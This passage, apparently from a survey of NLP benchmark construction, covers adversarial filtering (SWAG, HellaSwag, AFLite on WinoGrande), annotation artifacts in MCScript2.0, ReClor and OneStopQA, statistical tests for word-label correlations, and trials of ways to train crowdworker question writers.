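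The paper reports a 12% drop for TriAN, but the overall scores in the table differ by only eight points. The 12% figure matches TriAN's drop on questions that need script knowledge, from 79% to 67%, so quoting it for the whole dataset overstates the drop by half.

Part of the eight-point drop comes from the change in the mix of questions. If script questions had stayed at 27% of the dataset, TriAN's scores of 67% on script questions and 78% on the rest would have averaged about 75%, only five points below its score on MCScript. The models did equally well on new and old activities, so the new activities did not cause the drop.

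### How much of the fall belongs to the filter

MCScript2.0 changed both the questions and the way of choosing answers, just as MCTest's second batch had changed several things at once. This time the researchers tried to separate the effects. They made another version of MCScript2.0 with the same questions but chose the answers by the old method, and ran TriAN on it. They concluded that adversarial filtering accounts for about two thirds of TriAN's eight-point drop and the new questions for one third, which would be about five points and three points.

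This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of the two datasets, but it does not isolate the filter completely. The old method also chose right answers differently, taking the one with the fewest words in common with the passage instead of the one that most workers gave, so the two thirds measure the effect of changing both the right answers and the distractors. The paper reports the split only for TriAN and doesn't give TriAN's accuracy on the alternative version.

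The logistic regression's fall from 79% to 61% is the weakest evidence about difficulty, because it was the filtering model. The program chose the distractors that this model was most likely to misclassify as correct, so its score had to drop. It fell 18 points, from just behind TriAN to last place, while the attentive reader fell seven and TriAN eight. The model had also lost one of its best clues before any filtering, because "yes" had been the most influential word in an option and MCScript2.0 has no yes/no questions.

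The two neural networks are a fairer test, since the filtering used neither. They are not completely independent of the filter, however, because TriAN's features include counts of shared words, much like those of the logistic regression. Distractors that cause errors in one will therefore tend to cause errors in the other.

### What happened after the filter finished

The filter had brought the logistic regression's accuracy close to 50%, but the model scored 61% on the finished dataset. One possible reason is that people edited the answers by hand. Four student assistants deleted 3,388 questions that were duplicates or made no sense, and replaced inappropriate answers (2,977 distractors and 1,620 right answers).

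Some editing was unavoidable, for the same reason that SWAG needed a human check. But a distractor that an assistant adds by hand has not been tested against the classifier, so each replacement can weaken the filter's effect.

The exchanged distractors affect at most 15% of the final questions. Even if the logistic regression answered all of those correctly and got 50% of the rest right, it would score only 57.5%. The new right answers and the deletions may account for the remainder, or "close to chance" may have meant a few points above chance. Scores from before and after the editing would settle this, but the paper gives none for the finished filter.

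Option length also seems to have remained a clue. Si and colleagues found that always choosing the longer option scores 58.7% on MCScript2.0, compared with 55.0% on MCScript. The filtering model used length as a feature, so a perfect filter would have removed this advantage. The editing could have brought it back if the assistants tended to replace distractors with shorter ones.

### The same filter against BERT

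The logistic regression could find only the clues that its features describe. To look for other remaining clues, Si and colleagues trained BERT on parts of the items, as they had for MCScript. On MCScript2.0, BERT scored 68.1% with the options alone, 73.6% with the question added, and 83.9% with the full input. The corresponding scores on MCScript were 72.5%, 76.8%, and 87.7%.

After correction for guessing, the share of questions that BERT could answer without the passage fell from 54% to 47%, a small improvement for a dataset with entirely new questions and filtered distractors. BERT without the passage scored higher than the 72% that TriAN had scored with it, although the two scores come from different parts of the dataset.

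The comparison between the two datasets is not quite fair to MCScript2.0. Si and colleagues trained the model they tested on MCScript2.0 with both datasets' training questions, about 24,000 in all, but trained the one they tested on MCScript with only that dataset's 9,731. The extra data may have helped BERT find faint clues. They also had to use MCScript2.0's development set for testing, because its test set was not yet public. As with MCScript, some of the questions are about common knowledge, which a model can use legitimately. Still, BERT lost only three points while the logistic regression lost 18, which suggests that the filter worked mostly against the model used for filtering and others like it.

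MCScript2.0 came out in May 2019 and did not stay difficult for long. By November, five teams had entered another competition based on it. Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)*, report that the best system answered 90.6% of the test questions correctly, and 90.3% of those that need common sense. It used XLNet, a language model similar to BERT, and was trained on RACE, then SWAG, then MCScript2.0. Only two teams used databases of common-sense facts, and they came fourth and fifth.

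A score of 90.6% with the full passage does not show how much of that score came from artifacts. The organisers noticed that questions about when something happened were still among the hardest, which is consistent with these models being weaker on the order of events. They concluded that the field needed datasets in which models gain less from repetition in the training data and from earlier training on similar text.

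## 2019 to 2021: filters built on strong language models, and the objections to them

SWAG's filter had used four small networks. Within months of the dataset's release, a larger network, BERT, answered 86.7% of SWAG's validation questions correctly, close to the 88% that people scored. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked in *HellaSwag* how a model trained on Wikipedia and books could do so well at predicting the next caption of a video.

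### How BERT solved SWAG

BERT needed only 64 SWAG questions to beat the 59% that the best ELMo network had reached with the whole training set, but it needed about 16,000 to get near human accuracy. A model that could already predict what usually happens next should not need so many examples, so the researchers suspected that BERT was using them to learn patterns specific to the dataset. To check, they trained and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with some information removed.

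| What BERT received | Accuracy (%) | After correction for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7 | 82 |
| Endings only | 74.8 | 66 |
| Endings only, words shuffled | 60.4 | 47 |

When BERT was given the context, shuffling the words of each ending lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. With shuffled words and no context, it still scored 60.4%, slightly better than the ELMo network had scored with the context and the words in order. Some of the 74.8% that BERT scored on unshuffled endings without context may be legitimate, because SWAG's filter, by design, left in endings that are absurd in any context. But absurdity is much harder to recognise in a shuffled list of words, so the 60.4% is strong evidence that the program that wrote the distractors chose its words differently from people.

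The filter might have missed this because its networks were too weak, or because the pool of endings contained nothing better. To find out, Zellers and colleagues ran the filtering again with BERT-Large, the larger of the two standard versions of BERT, as the classifier. With the old pool of endings, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings written by GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, it fell below 30%. A stronger filter alone would not have fixed SWAG, because even the most convincing of the old endings were recognisably machine-written.

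### HellaSwag: the same loop with stronger parts

The researchers therefore built a new dataset, using GPT to write the distractors and BERT-Large to filter them. They kept one of SWAG's two sources of video captions and added paragraphs from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. One WikiHow distractor is advice to drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

Filtering was less effective on longer endings, since a longer text gives the program generating it more chances to make a detectable mistake. On WikiHow, it brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Those mistakes also help people pick the right ending. The researchers settled on two sentences, a length at which people scored 93.5% and BERT 41.1%.

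The video captions were much shorter, and many of the distractors that survived filtering were reasonable endings. BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%. Over several rounds, crowdworkers rated the endings and the researchers replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic. The researchers then kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%, but BERT-Large also rose, to 51.7% on the finished test set, so some of the difficulty created by the filter had come from distractors that were not really wrong.

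On the whole test set, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. GPT scored 41.7%, and the ELMo network, which had scored 59% on SWAG, scored 33.3%. BERT-Large was still the best model even though the filter had selected distractors to fool it.

Training on SWAG hardly helped BERT-Large answer the new questions. It scored 34.6% on HellaSwag overall and 28% on the WikiHow part. Zellers and colleagues concluded that solving SWAG had required little general common sense. That is probably right, but the scores were low partly because the filter had chosen distractors that BERT would misclassify.

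They also tried to predict how well later models would do on HellaSwag. They filtered WikiHow endings with BERT-Base, then tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). It scored 63%, which they took as reassurance that a stronger model would not simply solve the dataset. Extrapolating from the computing time used for existing models, they estimated that reaching human accuracy would take more than 100,000 years on one graphics processor, unless methods improved. Methods did improve, and the best score had reached 93% by 2021, according to a list in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022). The same list shows scores rising from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, the first dataset to use the next filter.

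### AFLite, step by step

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of spare distractors for every question and trains a new classifier in every round, which is slow if the classifier is BERT. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a filter that takes less compute. Because AFLite only deletes examples, it needs no spare distractors and can work on any finished dataset whose answers are labels or options.

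WinoGrande tests common sense with sentences that have a blank and two possible fillers. In the classic example of the type, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because the blank is too large, and the filler is "trophy"; if "large" becomes "small", the filler is "suitcase". Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions in such pairs for 40 cents a pair. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics more varied. After other workers had checked the answers, 53,000 questions remained, and the researchers filtered them as follows:

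1. Take 6,000 questions and use them to train RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT but trained on more text. Leave these questions out of the dataset.
2. Run RoBERTa once on each of the other 47,000 questions and store its representation of the question, a long list of numbers. These numbers stay fixed from now on.
3. Train 64 logistic regressions to predict the answer from the stored numbers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions.
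4. Let each classifier predict the answers to all the questions it did not train on. A question's predictability score is the share of these predictions that are right.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500, or when no more than 10,000 are left.

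In the first round, about 14 of the 64 classifiers train on a typical question, and the other 50 predict its answer. If 36 of the 50 are right, the question scores 36/50 = 0.72 and stays for that round. If 43 are right, it scores 0.86, which is high enough for deletion, but it is deleted only if it is among the top 500. If it is not, it gets a new score in the next round, which may well be lower because the classifiers can no longer learn from the deleted questions that shared its clue.

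The filter left 12,282 questions, which would take about 70 rounds of removing 500 questions each. That means training about 4,500 classifiers, but each is a simple model that uses stored numbers. The scores become less precise as questions are removed. When 12,282 questions are left and each classifier trains on 10,000 of them, only about 12 classifiers predict the answer to any one question, and nine correct predictions are enough to delete it. Those classifiers also share most of their training questions, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

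AFLite found patterns that a word count would miss. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks, because it finds either the balls or the blocks exciting in one question and dull in the other. No single word reveals the answer, but a model can learn to match the pleasant word with the thing the monkey likes. However, the filter sometimes deleted only one question of a pair, and about a third of the surviving questions have no partner. In a complete pair, every shared word appears once with each answer and so cannot be a clue. The questions without a partner lost that protection.

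People scored 94.0% on the filtered test set, and RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 questions, most of which the filter had deleted. Chance is 50%. When RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance, but it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions drawn at random from the full training set. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the filter removed only artifacts. If RoBERTa had learned only shortcuts from the deleted questions, they should have helped little on a test set from which the same filter had removed those shortcuts. Either RoBERTa also learned some common sense from them, or it learned clues too complicated for a logistic regression to find.

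### Accuracy inside the dataset and on outside tests

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a theoretical basis and tried it on other datasets. The ideal filter would look at every subset *S* with at least *n* items and choose the one on which classifiers do worst. The quantity to minimise is the classifiers' expected accuracy on items they did not train on, which is the average of the items' predictability scores:

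R(S) = (1/|S|) × the sum of p(i) over all items *i* in *S*

Here *p(i)* is the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of *S* that excludes item *i* correctly predicts the label of *i*. There are too many subsets to try them all, so AFLite repeatedly deletes the items with the highest *p(i)* and re-estimates the scores of the rest. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best subset, because each deletion changes the scores of the remaining items.

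Deleting pairs in small steps, as AFLite does, left a harder version of SNLI than deleting them all at once. When Le Bras and colleagues used a single model to remove the most predictable pairs in one pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs. After AFLite, it scored 62.6% on a set of the same size. The table compares accuracy before and after filtering on SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI. SNLI and MultiNLI consist of sentence pairs. QNLI, the closest of the three to a reading test, is made from SQuAD, and the model has to say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Partial input means the second sentence alone in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the sentence without the question in QNLI.

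| | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, before (%) | 92.6 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, after (%) | 62.6 | 66.2 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa with partial input, before (%) | 72.0 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa with partial input, after (%) | 48.5 | 44.4 | 59.4 |

Filtering cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the drop in accuracy. A model trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs scored 88.3% on the original test questions. Partial-input scores fell much less on QNLI than on SNLI, and on QNLI they stayed above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

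Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that the filter may delete items that are simply easy. A classifier using RoBERTa's representations can be right because of an artifact or because the representations capture the sentences' meaning, and the predictability score is the same in both cases.

If filtering removes shortcuts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on tests that don't contain them. To test this, the researchers used a milder filter that left 182,000 SNLI pairs. One outside test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it assumes that similar wording means similar meaning. On its three parts, the model trained on the full data scored 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7%, and the model trained on the filtered data scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%. Training on a random selection of the same size gave lower scores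 than either. The third result varied a lot between runs, but the direction is consistent. On two collections of more general tests, filtered and full training data gave similar results.

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) adapted AFLite to span questions in *Generalized but not Robust?*. They divided Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, into ten parts and trained a model on each combination of nine. They tested each model on the remaining part with the question withheld, and filtered out the items it answered best. They confirmed that training on filtered data helped on outside tests for sentence pairs, but for span questions it lowered accuracy on other reading datasets. Their version uses neither linear classifiers nor repeated rounds, so the failure may be due to the adaptation rather than to AFLite. The result is still a reason not to assume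 that a filter that works for sentence pairs will work for reading comprehension.

### ReClor: sorting the questions and keeping them all

Filtering can delete questions that should have been kept. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead kept every question and reported two scores. The dataset contains 6,138 reading questions that require logical reasoning, such as finding the flaw in an argument. Most come from the GMAT and LSAT, two American admission tests for graduate study. Although professionals wrote the questions, the answer options still contained clues to the correct answer. Five language models that saw only the options scored between 41.7% and 43.2% on the 1,000 test questions, where chance is 25%.

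To find the questions responsible, Yu and colleagues trained each of the five models four times with different random starting points. A question went into the Easy set if any model got it right all four times. A model guessing at random would do this for only 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, of the questions. The Easy set contained 440 questions, and the other 560 formed the Hard set.

The calculation assumes that the four runs are independent, but they are not. If a model always picks the longest option, and that option is right 28% of the time, the model gets the same 280 questions right in every run. All 280 then count as easy, although only 4% of questions are answerable from length after correction for guessing. For the five actual models, the corrected share is 22% to 24%, about half the size of the Easy set. Different models may have used different clues, but many of the 440 are probably sound questions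 on which a model's consistent tendency to pick certain options happened to give the right answer.

The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa-large, which was not used in the sorting, and for ten graduate students, who answered ten questions each.

| | All (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| Question and options | 45.8 | 72.0 | 25.2 |
| Full input | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
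| Full input, trained on RACE first | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

The best RoBERTa model did slightly better than the students overall but was 13 points behind them on the Hard set, a weakness the overall score didn't show. The students' percentages work out to 24 of 42 easy questions and 39 of 58 hard ones, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. These results at least give no sign that the Hard questions are harder for people or more often faulty, which is the usual risk when a model selects the questions.

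The Hard set is also less distorted than Sugawara and colleagues' hard subset of MCTest, where the reader scored 4.3%. RoBERTa's options-only score of 22.5% is close to chance, so the clues mostly no longer help the model, but they don't clearly point it to wrong answers either. Adding the question and passage raised accuracy by 17.5 points on the Hard set and by only six on the Easy set, so the Hard score is more informative about reading.

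### Is a filtered test fair to every model?

HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the filtered SNLI all relied on one family of language models to decide which items were too easy. This could be unfair, because the choice of filter can give equally good models different scores. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both solve the same 70, each solves ten that the other misses, and neither solves the last ten. If a filter removes everything that model A solves, 20 questions remain. Model B gets ten of them right and scores 50%, while A scores zero. Using B as the filter would reverse the scores.

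AFLite is less direct than this, because it uses simple classifiers and a partly trained version of the model. To see whether the problem still arises, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models and then tested all 18 on every filtered version. The datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice sets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Cosmos QA is a reading test that requires common sense about everyday situations.

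Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that it filtered only the evaluation questions. They trained the classifiers on the training set alone, and in each round they removed every evaluation question that scored above the threshold, with no limit on how many. They trained all the tested models on the full training data, so differences in the models' scores came only from the choice of test questions. They averaged the results over several runs.

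Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models evaluated. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI questions. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models still scored well above chance after filtering.

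The ranking of the models depended on which model did the filtering. This was worst for SNLI and MultiNLI, where a strong filtering model scrambled the ranking. On the two multiple-choice datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied with the filter. Some of this reordering would happen on any very hard test, because when all 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a handful of questions can move a model several places.

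Almost every model dropped in the ranking when it was tested on a dataset that it had filtered itself, often by several places, and none rose. This pattern is harder to attribute to noise, because although the top models could only fall, those in the middle could have moved either way. BERT-Large's first place on HellaSwag is consistent with the pattern, since a model can keep its lead despite the handicap, and the lead might have been larger if another model had filtered the dataset.

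Phang and colleagues also used the five crowdworker labels on each evaluation pair in SNLI and MultiNLI to compare human agreement on the pairs that filtering removed and kept. Pairs removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Among the remaining pairs, agreement was lower when the filtering model was stronger. Those pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and agreement rates alone are not enough to determine which. The finding fits the ten-point drop in human accuracy on filtered SNLI, and it means that rankings on filtered tests depend heavily on the questions whose answers are most open to dispute. Cosmos QA has no comparable labels, so it is unclear whether the same happens with reading-comprehension questions.

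The researchers did not reject filtering, but they advised testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it. Filtering with several models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would take more resources, and they expected it to keep selecting disputed items because all 18 models had done so. For those items, they suggested collecting more labels and asking models to predict how people's answers divide, instead of marking one answer as right.

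### Why small habits leave so many clues

A filter stops when its own classifiers fail, but this does not define a clean dataset. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict definition, under which no single word in a test of language understanding should by itself carry any information about the answer. If there are two possible labels, each should therefore be correct for exactly half of the items that contain any given word. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a competent reader needs the rest of the sentence to interpret it, because a reviewer can also write that a film was anything but amazing.

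Gardner and colleagues then asked what happens when writers have a slight habit. In their model, a person thinks of items from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever an item combines a certain word with the label "negative", the person rejects it with probability *r* and thinks of another. Of the items with that word, all the positive ones get through, but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones. The probability that an item with the word is positive is then

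p = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

This is 50% without the habit, 56% if the writer rejects one in five, and 100% if the writer rejects them all. The researchers suggest only that the outcome looks as if people think this way, not that they do.

The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice test with four options. Of the options containing a word unrelated to the answer, 25% should be correct. If writers discard a share *r* of the distractors that contain the word, this becomes 1/(4 − 3*r*), so discarding one in three raises it to 33%.

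To decide whether such a difference could be luck, the researchers used a standard statistical test. If a word appears *n* times, the observed share is *p̂* and the share expected without any habit is *p₀*, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If a word appears in 400 options and 33% of them are right, where 25% would be expected, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75/400) = 0.0217, and *z* is 0.08/0.0217, or about 3.7. For one word chosen in advance, a *z* above 2.3 would be significant at the 1% level. But a dataset has thousands of words, and some will deviate by luck. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues used a correction that raises the threshold to about 5, so a word with a *z* of 3.7 would not count as an artifact.

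The threshold also helps check lists of suspicious words. Yu and colleagues reported that "motive" was the word most strongly linked to correct options in ReClor, with 65.2% of its 23 appearances in those options. That gives a *z* of about 4.5, which is below the threshold for a vocabulary of ReClor's size.

*z* grows with the square root of *n*, so four times as much data doubles it. If the word in the example appeared in 1,600 options, still with 33% right, *z* would be 7.4. Collecting more questions from writers with the same habits therefore doesn't remove the clue, and makes it easier for a model to learn. Hiring more writers helps only as far as their habits differ, and they all read the same instructions. A clue with a high *z* can still be of little use. If a word appears in 100,000 options and 26% of them are right, its *z* is 7.3, but choosing those options beats guessing by only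 one percentage point.

In SNLI, a very large number of words passed the threshold. They included words already known to reveal the label, like "nobody", and common words with only a slight imbalance, such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". To test whether models learn these links between words and labels, the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time as its only input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. The model rated the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probable for the high group. Single words are unusual input for a model trained on sentences, so the test shows that the model learned the links but not how much it relies on them in whole sentences.

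Gardner and colleagues also ran their test on a filtered subset of SNLI. It came from a method related to AFLite, which selects the training items that a model finds "ambiguous", meaning that its confidence in the right label keeps changing during training. After balancing the labels, they compared this subset with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words exceeded the test's threshold in the filtered subset, and weak links between words and labels were reduced as well as strong ones. A filter that does not target individual words can thus remove many word clues at once. They still found it unsatisfying to delete a whole item because of one word, since for a word like "nobody" this could remove nearly every example of its use. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) filtered more directly, using the *z* statistic itself to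 reject the items that contributed most to such links.

### Can a dataset be free of word clues, and should it be?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that words correlate with labels almost everywhere, with or without bias. In a restaurant review that calls the pizza amazing, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" would leave the review favourable, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" would not. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the ordinary sense, because it reflects the tastes of these reviewers and could disappear with a different group.

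Eisenstein also showed that, in a simple model of such sentences, "amazing" and the verb before it are both uninformative only if reviewers write "wasn't" exactly as often as "was", in favourable and unfavourable reviews alike. Real reviewers don't write this way, and a dataset that fails this condition is not biased in any reasonable sense. The *z* test can therefore list suspicious links between words and labels, but someone who knows the task has to decide which are artifacts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the label really does depend on many of the features researchers call spurious.

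The distinction also applies to answer options. Padding an option with words that don't change its meaning cannot make it right or wrong, so a link between length and the right answer is an artifact. But changing "sometimes" to "always" can easily make a true option false. If options with "always" are usually wrong, part of the reason may be that sweeping claims are usually wrong, and a dataset in which the word didn't help predict the answer would need an unnatural number of true sweeping claims.

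Schwartz and Stanovsky made a different objection to balancing, using a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' definition. But a model can memorise the pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing pairs of words as well would fix this, but the same problem would arise with groups of three. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the text predicts the label, so a model has nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky left open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the artifacts and still leave enough to learn from.

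They also doubted that such a point would be desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased. A model trained on data in which gifts please people only half the time would lack that assumption when a text didn't state the recipient's reaction.

This argument is stronger for training than for testing. In a reading test, the answer is supposed to depend on the passage. A model that assumes the recipient was pleased may be making a sensible guess, but a correct guess doesn't show that it read the story. Balancing the test questions but not the training data would address both concerns, although a model could still lose points by applying patterns it learned from the training data.

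Schwartz and Stanovsky preferred to change how researchers use datasets. They proposed giving models more context and letting them decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They also proposed moving away from training on large datasets and instead testing models that have seen few or no examples of the task. Such models have little opportunity to learn the habits of a particular group of writers.

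## 2020 to 2022: better-written questions as an alternative to filtering

Statistical filters are applied to finished questions. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups instead tried to keep artifacts out during writing, as Richardson and colleagues had done in 2013 with a few rules for MCTest's writers. The later groups used stricter rules, better-trained writers, and trial runs with human readers or models. Most also ran partial-input tests on the finished questions, so their results can be compared.

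### A role for each wrong option

The most detailed rules are those of Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, which fix how each of the four options relates to the passage. The annotator marks a critical span, the stretch of the passage that a reader has to understand to answer the question, and a distractor span, which supplies material for one of the wrong options. The four options are:

- A, the right answer, which should normally not repeat the critical span word for word;
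- B, a plausible misreading of the critical span;
- C, which draws on the distractor span, either by borrowing its words or by stating something true that does not answer the question;
- D, which sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

One passage is about the right of indigenous people in Bolivia to chew coca leaves, and mentions a 1961 convention that governs international drugs policy. The question asks for the convention's purpose, and the right answer is to regulate international policy on drugs. Option B is to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew the leaves, and option C is to discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which the passage also mentions. Option D is to negotiate extradition agreements for drug traffickers, which is a sensible purpose for such a treaty but never comes up in the passage.

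Each distractor blocks a different shortcut. A model that matches words in the options to the passage will find matches for A, B and C. A reader who finds the right sentence but doesn't understand it still has to choose between A and B. Option D is meant to attract people who guess from general knowledge.

Other rules deal with clues from comparing the options. Ideally, all four have similar wording or all four differ. If three are alike and one stands out, the odd one should be the right answer no more often than it is any one type of distractor. Writers should avoid making B the opposite of A, presumably because opposites suggest that one of them is right. The options should also be about the same length. In the finished dataset, the four types average 7.2, 7.6, 8.1 and 6.9 words.

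Berzak and colleagues applied the rules to 30 articles from the *Guardian* newspaper, each in its original form and two simplified versions. The result, OneStopQA, has three questions for each of 162 paragraphs, or 486 in all. After a second annotator had reviewed the drafts, the researchers ran a pilot on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, with 96 people per article. Participants first guessed the answer from the question and options, then read the paragraph, and then answered again without looking at it. Each question had answers from 32 people, and the researchers looked again at any question with one of these results:

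| Result in the pilot | Suspected problem |
|---|---|
| More than 60% right before reading | Guessable |
| Less than 50% right after reading | Faulty question or options |
| More than 95% right after reading | Too easy |
| More than 30% choosing the same distractor after reading | Faulty distractor |
| More than 30 points between the simplest and original versions | Suits only one version |

The first threshold, 60%, is lenient. A question could pass even if almost half the participants knew the answer before reading. If 47% knew it and the rest guessed at random among the four options, about 60% would answer correctly.

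### OneStopQA and RACE

Berzak and colleagues tested the effect of the rules by comparing OneStopQA with RACE, which consists of school exam questions. They trained a separate RoBERTa model on each partial version of the items, and also asked people to guess the answers without the passage. The last row shows the share of questions that all three human judges said did not have exactly one right answer. All figures are percentages.

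| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa, question and options | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa, options only | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| RoBERTa, passage and options | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| People, question and options | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| People in the laboratory, full input | 84.7 | 95.3 |
| Invalid questions | 18.3 | 3.4 |

After correction for guessing, RoBERTa could answer 29% of the RACE questions and 16% of the OneStopQA questions without the passage. Some of this difference may come from the training data. RoBERTa could learn the habits of RACE's writers from about 88,000 questions, while each OneStopQA model was trained on only 18 articles, or roughly 290 different questions. But the people who guessed had no such training and also did about seven points worse on OneStopQA, so its questions do seem harder to guess.

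The judges also found 18.3% of the exam questions invalid, and 22.5% in the high-school part, whereas RACE's creators had estimated 5.5%. Ambiguous questions, like giveaways, therefore also occur outside crowdsourced datasets. Because of these faults, Berzak and colleagues estimated that RACE scores above 88.8% would no longer reflect better reading, and RoBERTa was already within six points of that.

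A pilot with human guessers can remove the questions that people can guess and still leave many that a model can guess. The researchers also found that people and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions and 12% of the OneStopQA questions. If their guesses were unrelated, the expected figures would be 18.5% (47.1% of 39.3%) and 11.9%. If they had been able to answer the same questions, the figure for RACE would have been about 26%. The researchers suspected that RoBERTa had learned statistical patterns that people find hard to notice.

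The comparison reverses when the question is withheld, with RoBERTa scoring eight points higher on OneStopQA than on RACE. Berzak and colleagues think this happens because the passage always states or directly implies the right answer. A model can check each option against the text and reject D, which has no support, and often B, which reflects a misreading of the passage. RoBERTa chose D only 2.4% of the time. Checking options this way involves some reading, but the question often matters little. Requiring C to always be a true statement might help, because the passage alone could then not rule it out.

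### Training the writers

The researchers could afford several rounds of revision for 486 questions. Larger datasets depend on crowdworkers, and Nangia and colleagues ran a randomised trial of four ways to manage them. They assigned Mechanical Turk workers at random to one of four groups and collected about 1,500 questions from each:

- The baseline group simply wrote questions.
- The explanation group also wrote one to three sentences about the reasoning each question needed.
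- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial, then wrote questions in three small rounds. Language researchers graded the work after each round, sent comments, and let the best 80% continue.
- The crowd-feedback group did the same, but after the first round the best workers took over the grading.

In the two feedback groups, about 20% of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, and only questions from that round counted. The researchers then took a RoBERTa model already trained on RACE and fine-tuned it on parts of the items. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, the accuracy of a rule that uses only option length, and the cost per question.

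| | No question | No passage | Options only | Length rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 34.2 | $1.75 |
| Explanation | 57.9 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 31.7 | $2.00 |
| Crowd feedback | 57.7 | 43.9 | 35.2 | 31.5 | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 52.0 | 42.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback lowered the score without the question by 18 points, probably because the options changed. Baseline workers wrote options averaging 3.7 words and often copied the short ones straight from the passage, where a model could look for them. After expert feedback, options averaged 9.1 words and were more often paraphrases.

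Feedback did not improve the other two scores. After correction for guessing, RoBERTa could answer about 23% of the baseline questions without the passage, and 24% of those written after expert feedback. Yet all the workers had been told to write distractors that would fool someone who hadn't read carefully. Right answers were also longer than distractors in all four groups, and length alone accounted for nearly all of the expert-feedback group's options-only score. A rule about length like the one in STARC might have removed that clue with little effort.

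The questions did become harder for RoBERTa. On those where all the human raters agreed, its score fell from 92.1% in the baseline group to 85.4% in the expert-feedback group, while people scored 99% in both. A question can thus be harder to answer from the full passage without being any harder to guess. The trial also cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of selection, because the feedback groups lost most of their writers during the trial.

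Requiring writers to give explanations made little difference to how difficult their questions were. The researchers read 100 of the explanations and found that 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The score without the question still fell by 12 points in this group, as much as with crowd feedback, so having to write even a poor explanation may have changed how people wrote their answer options.

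### Do harder passages help?

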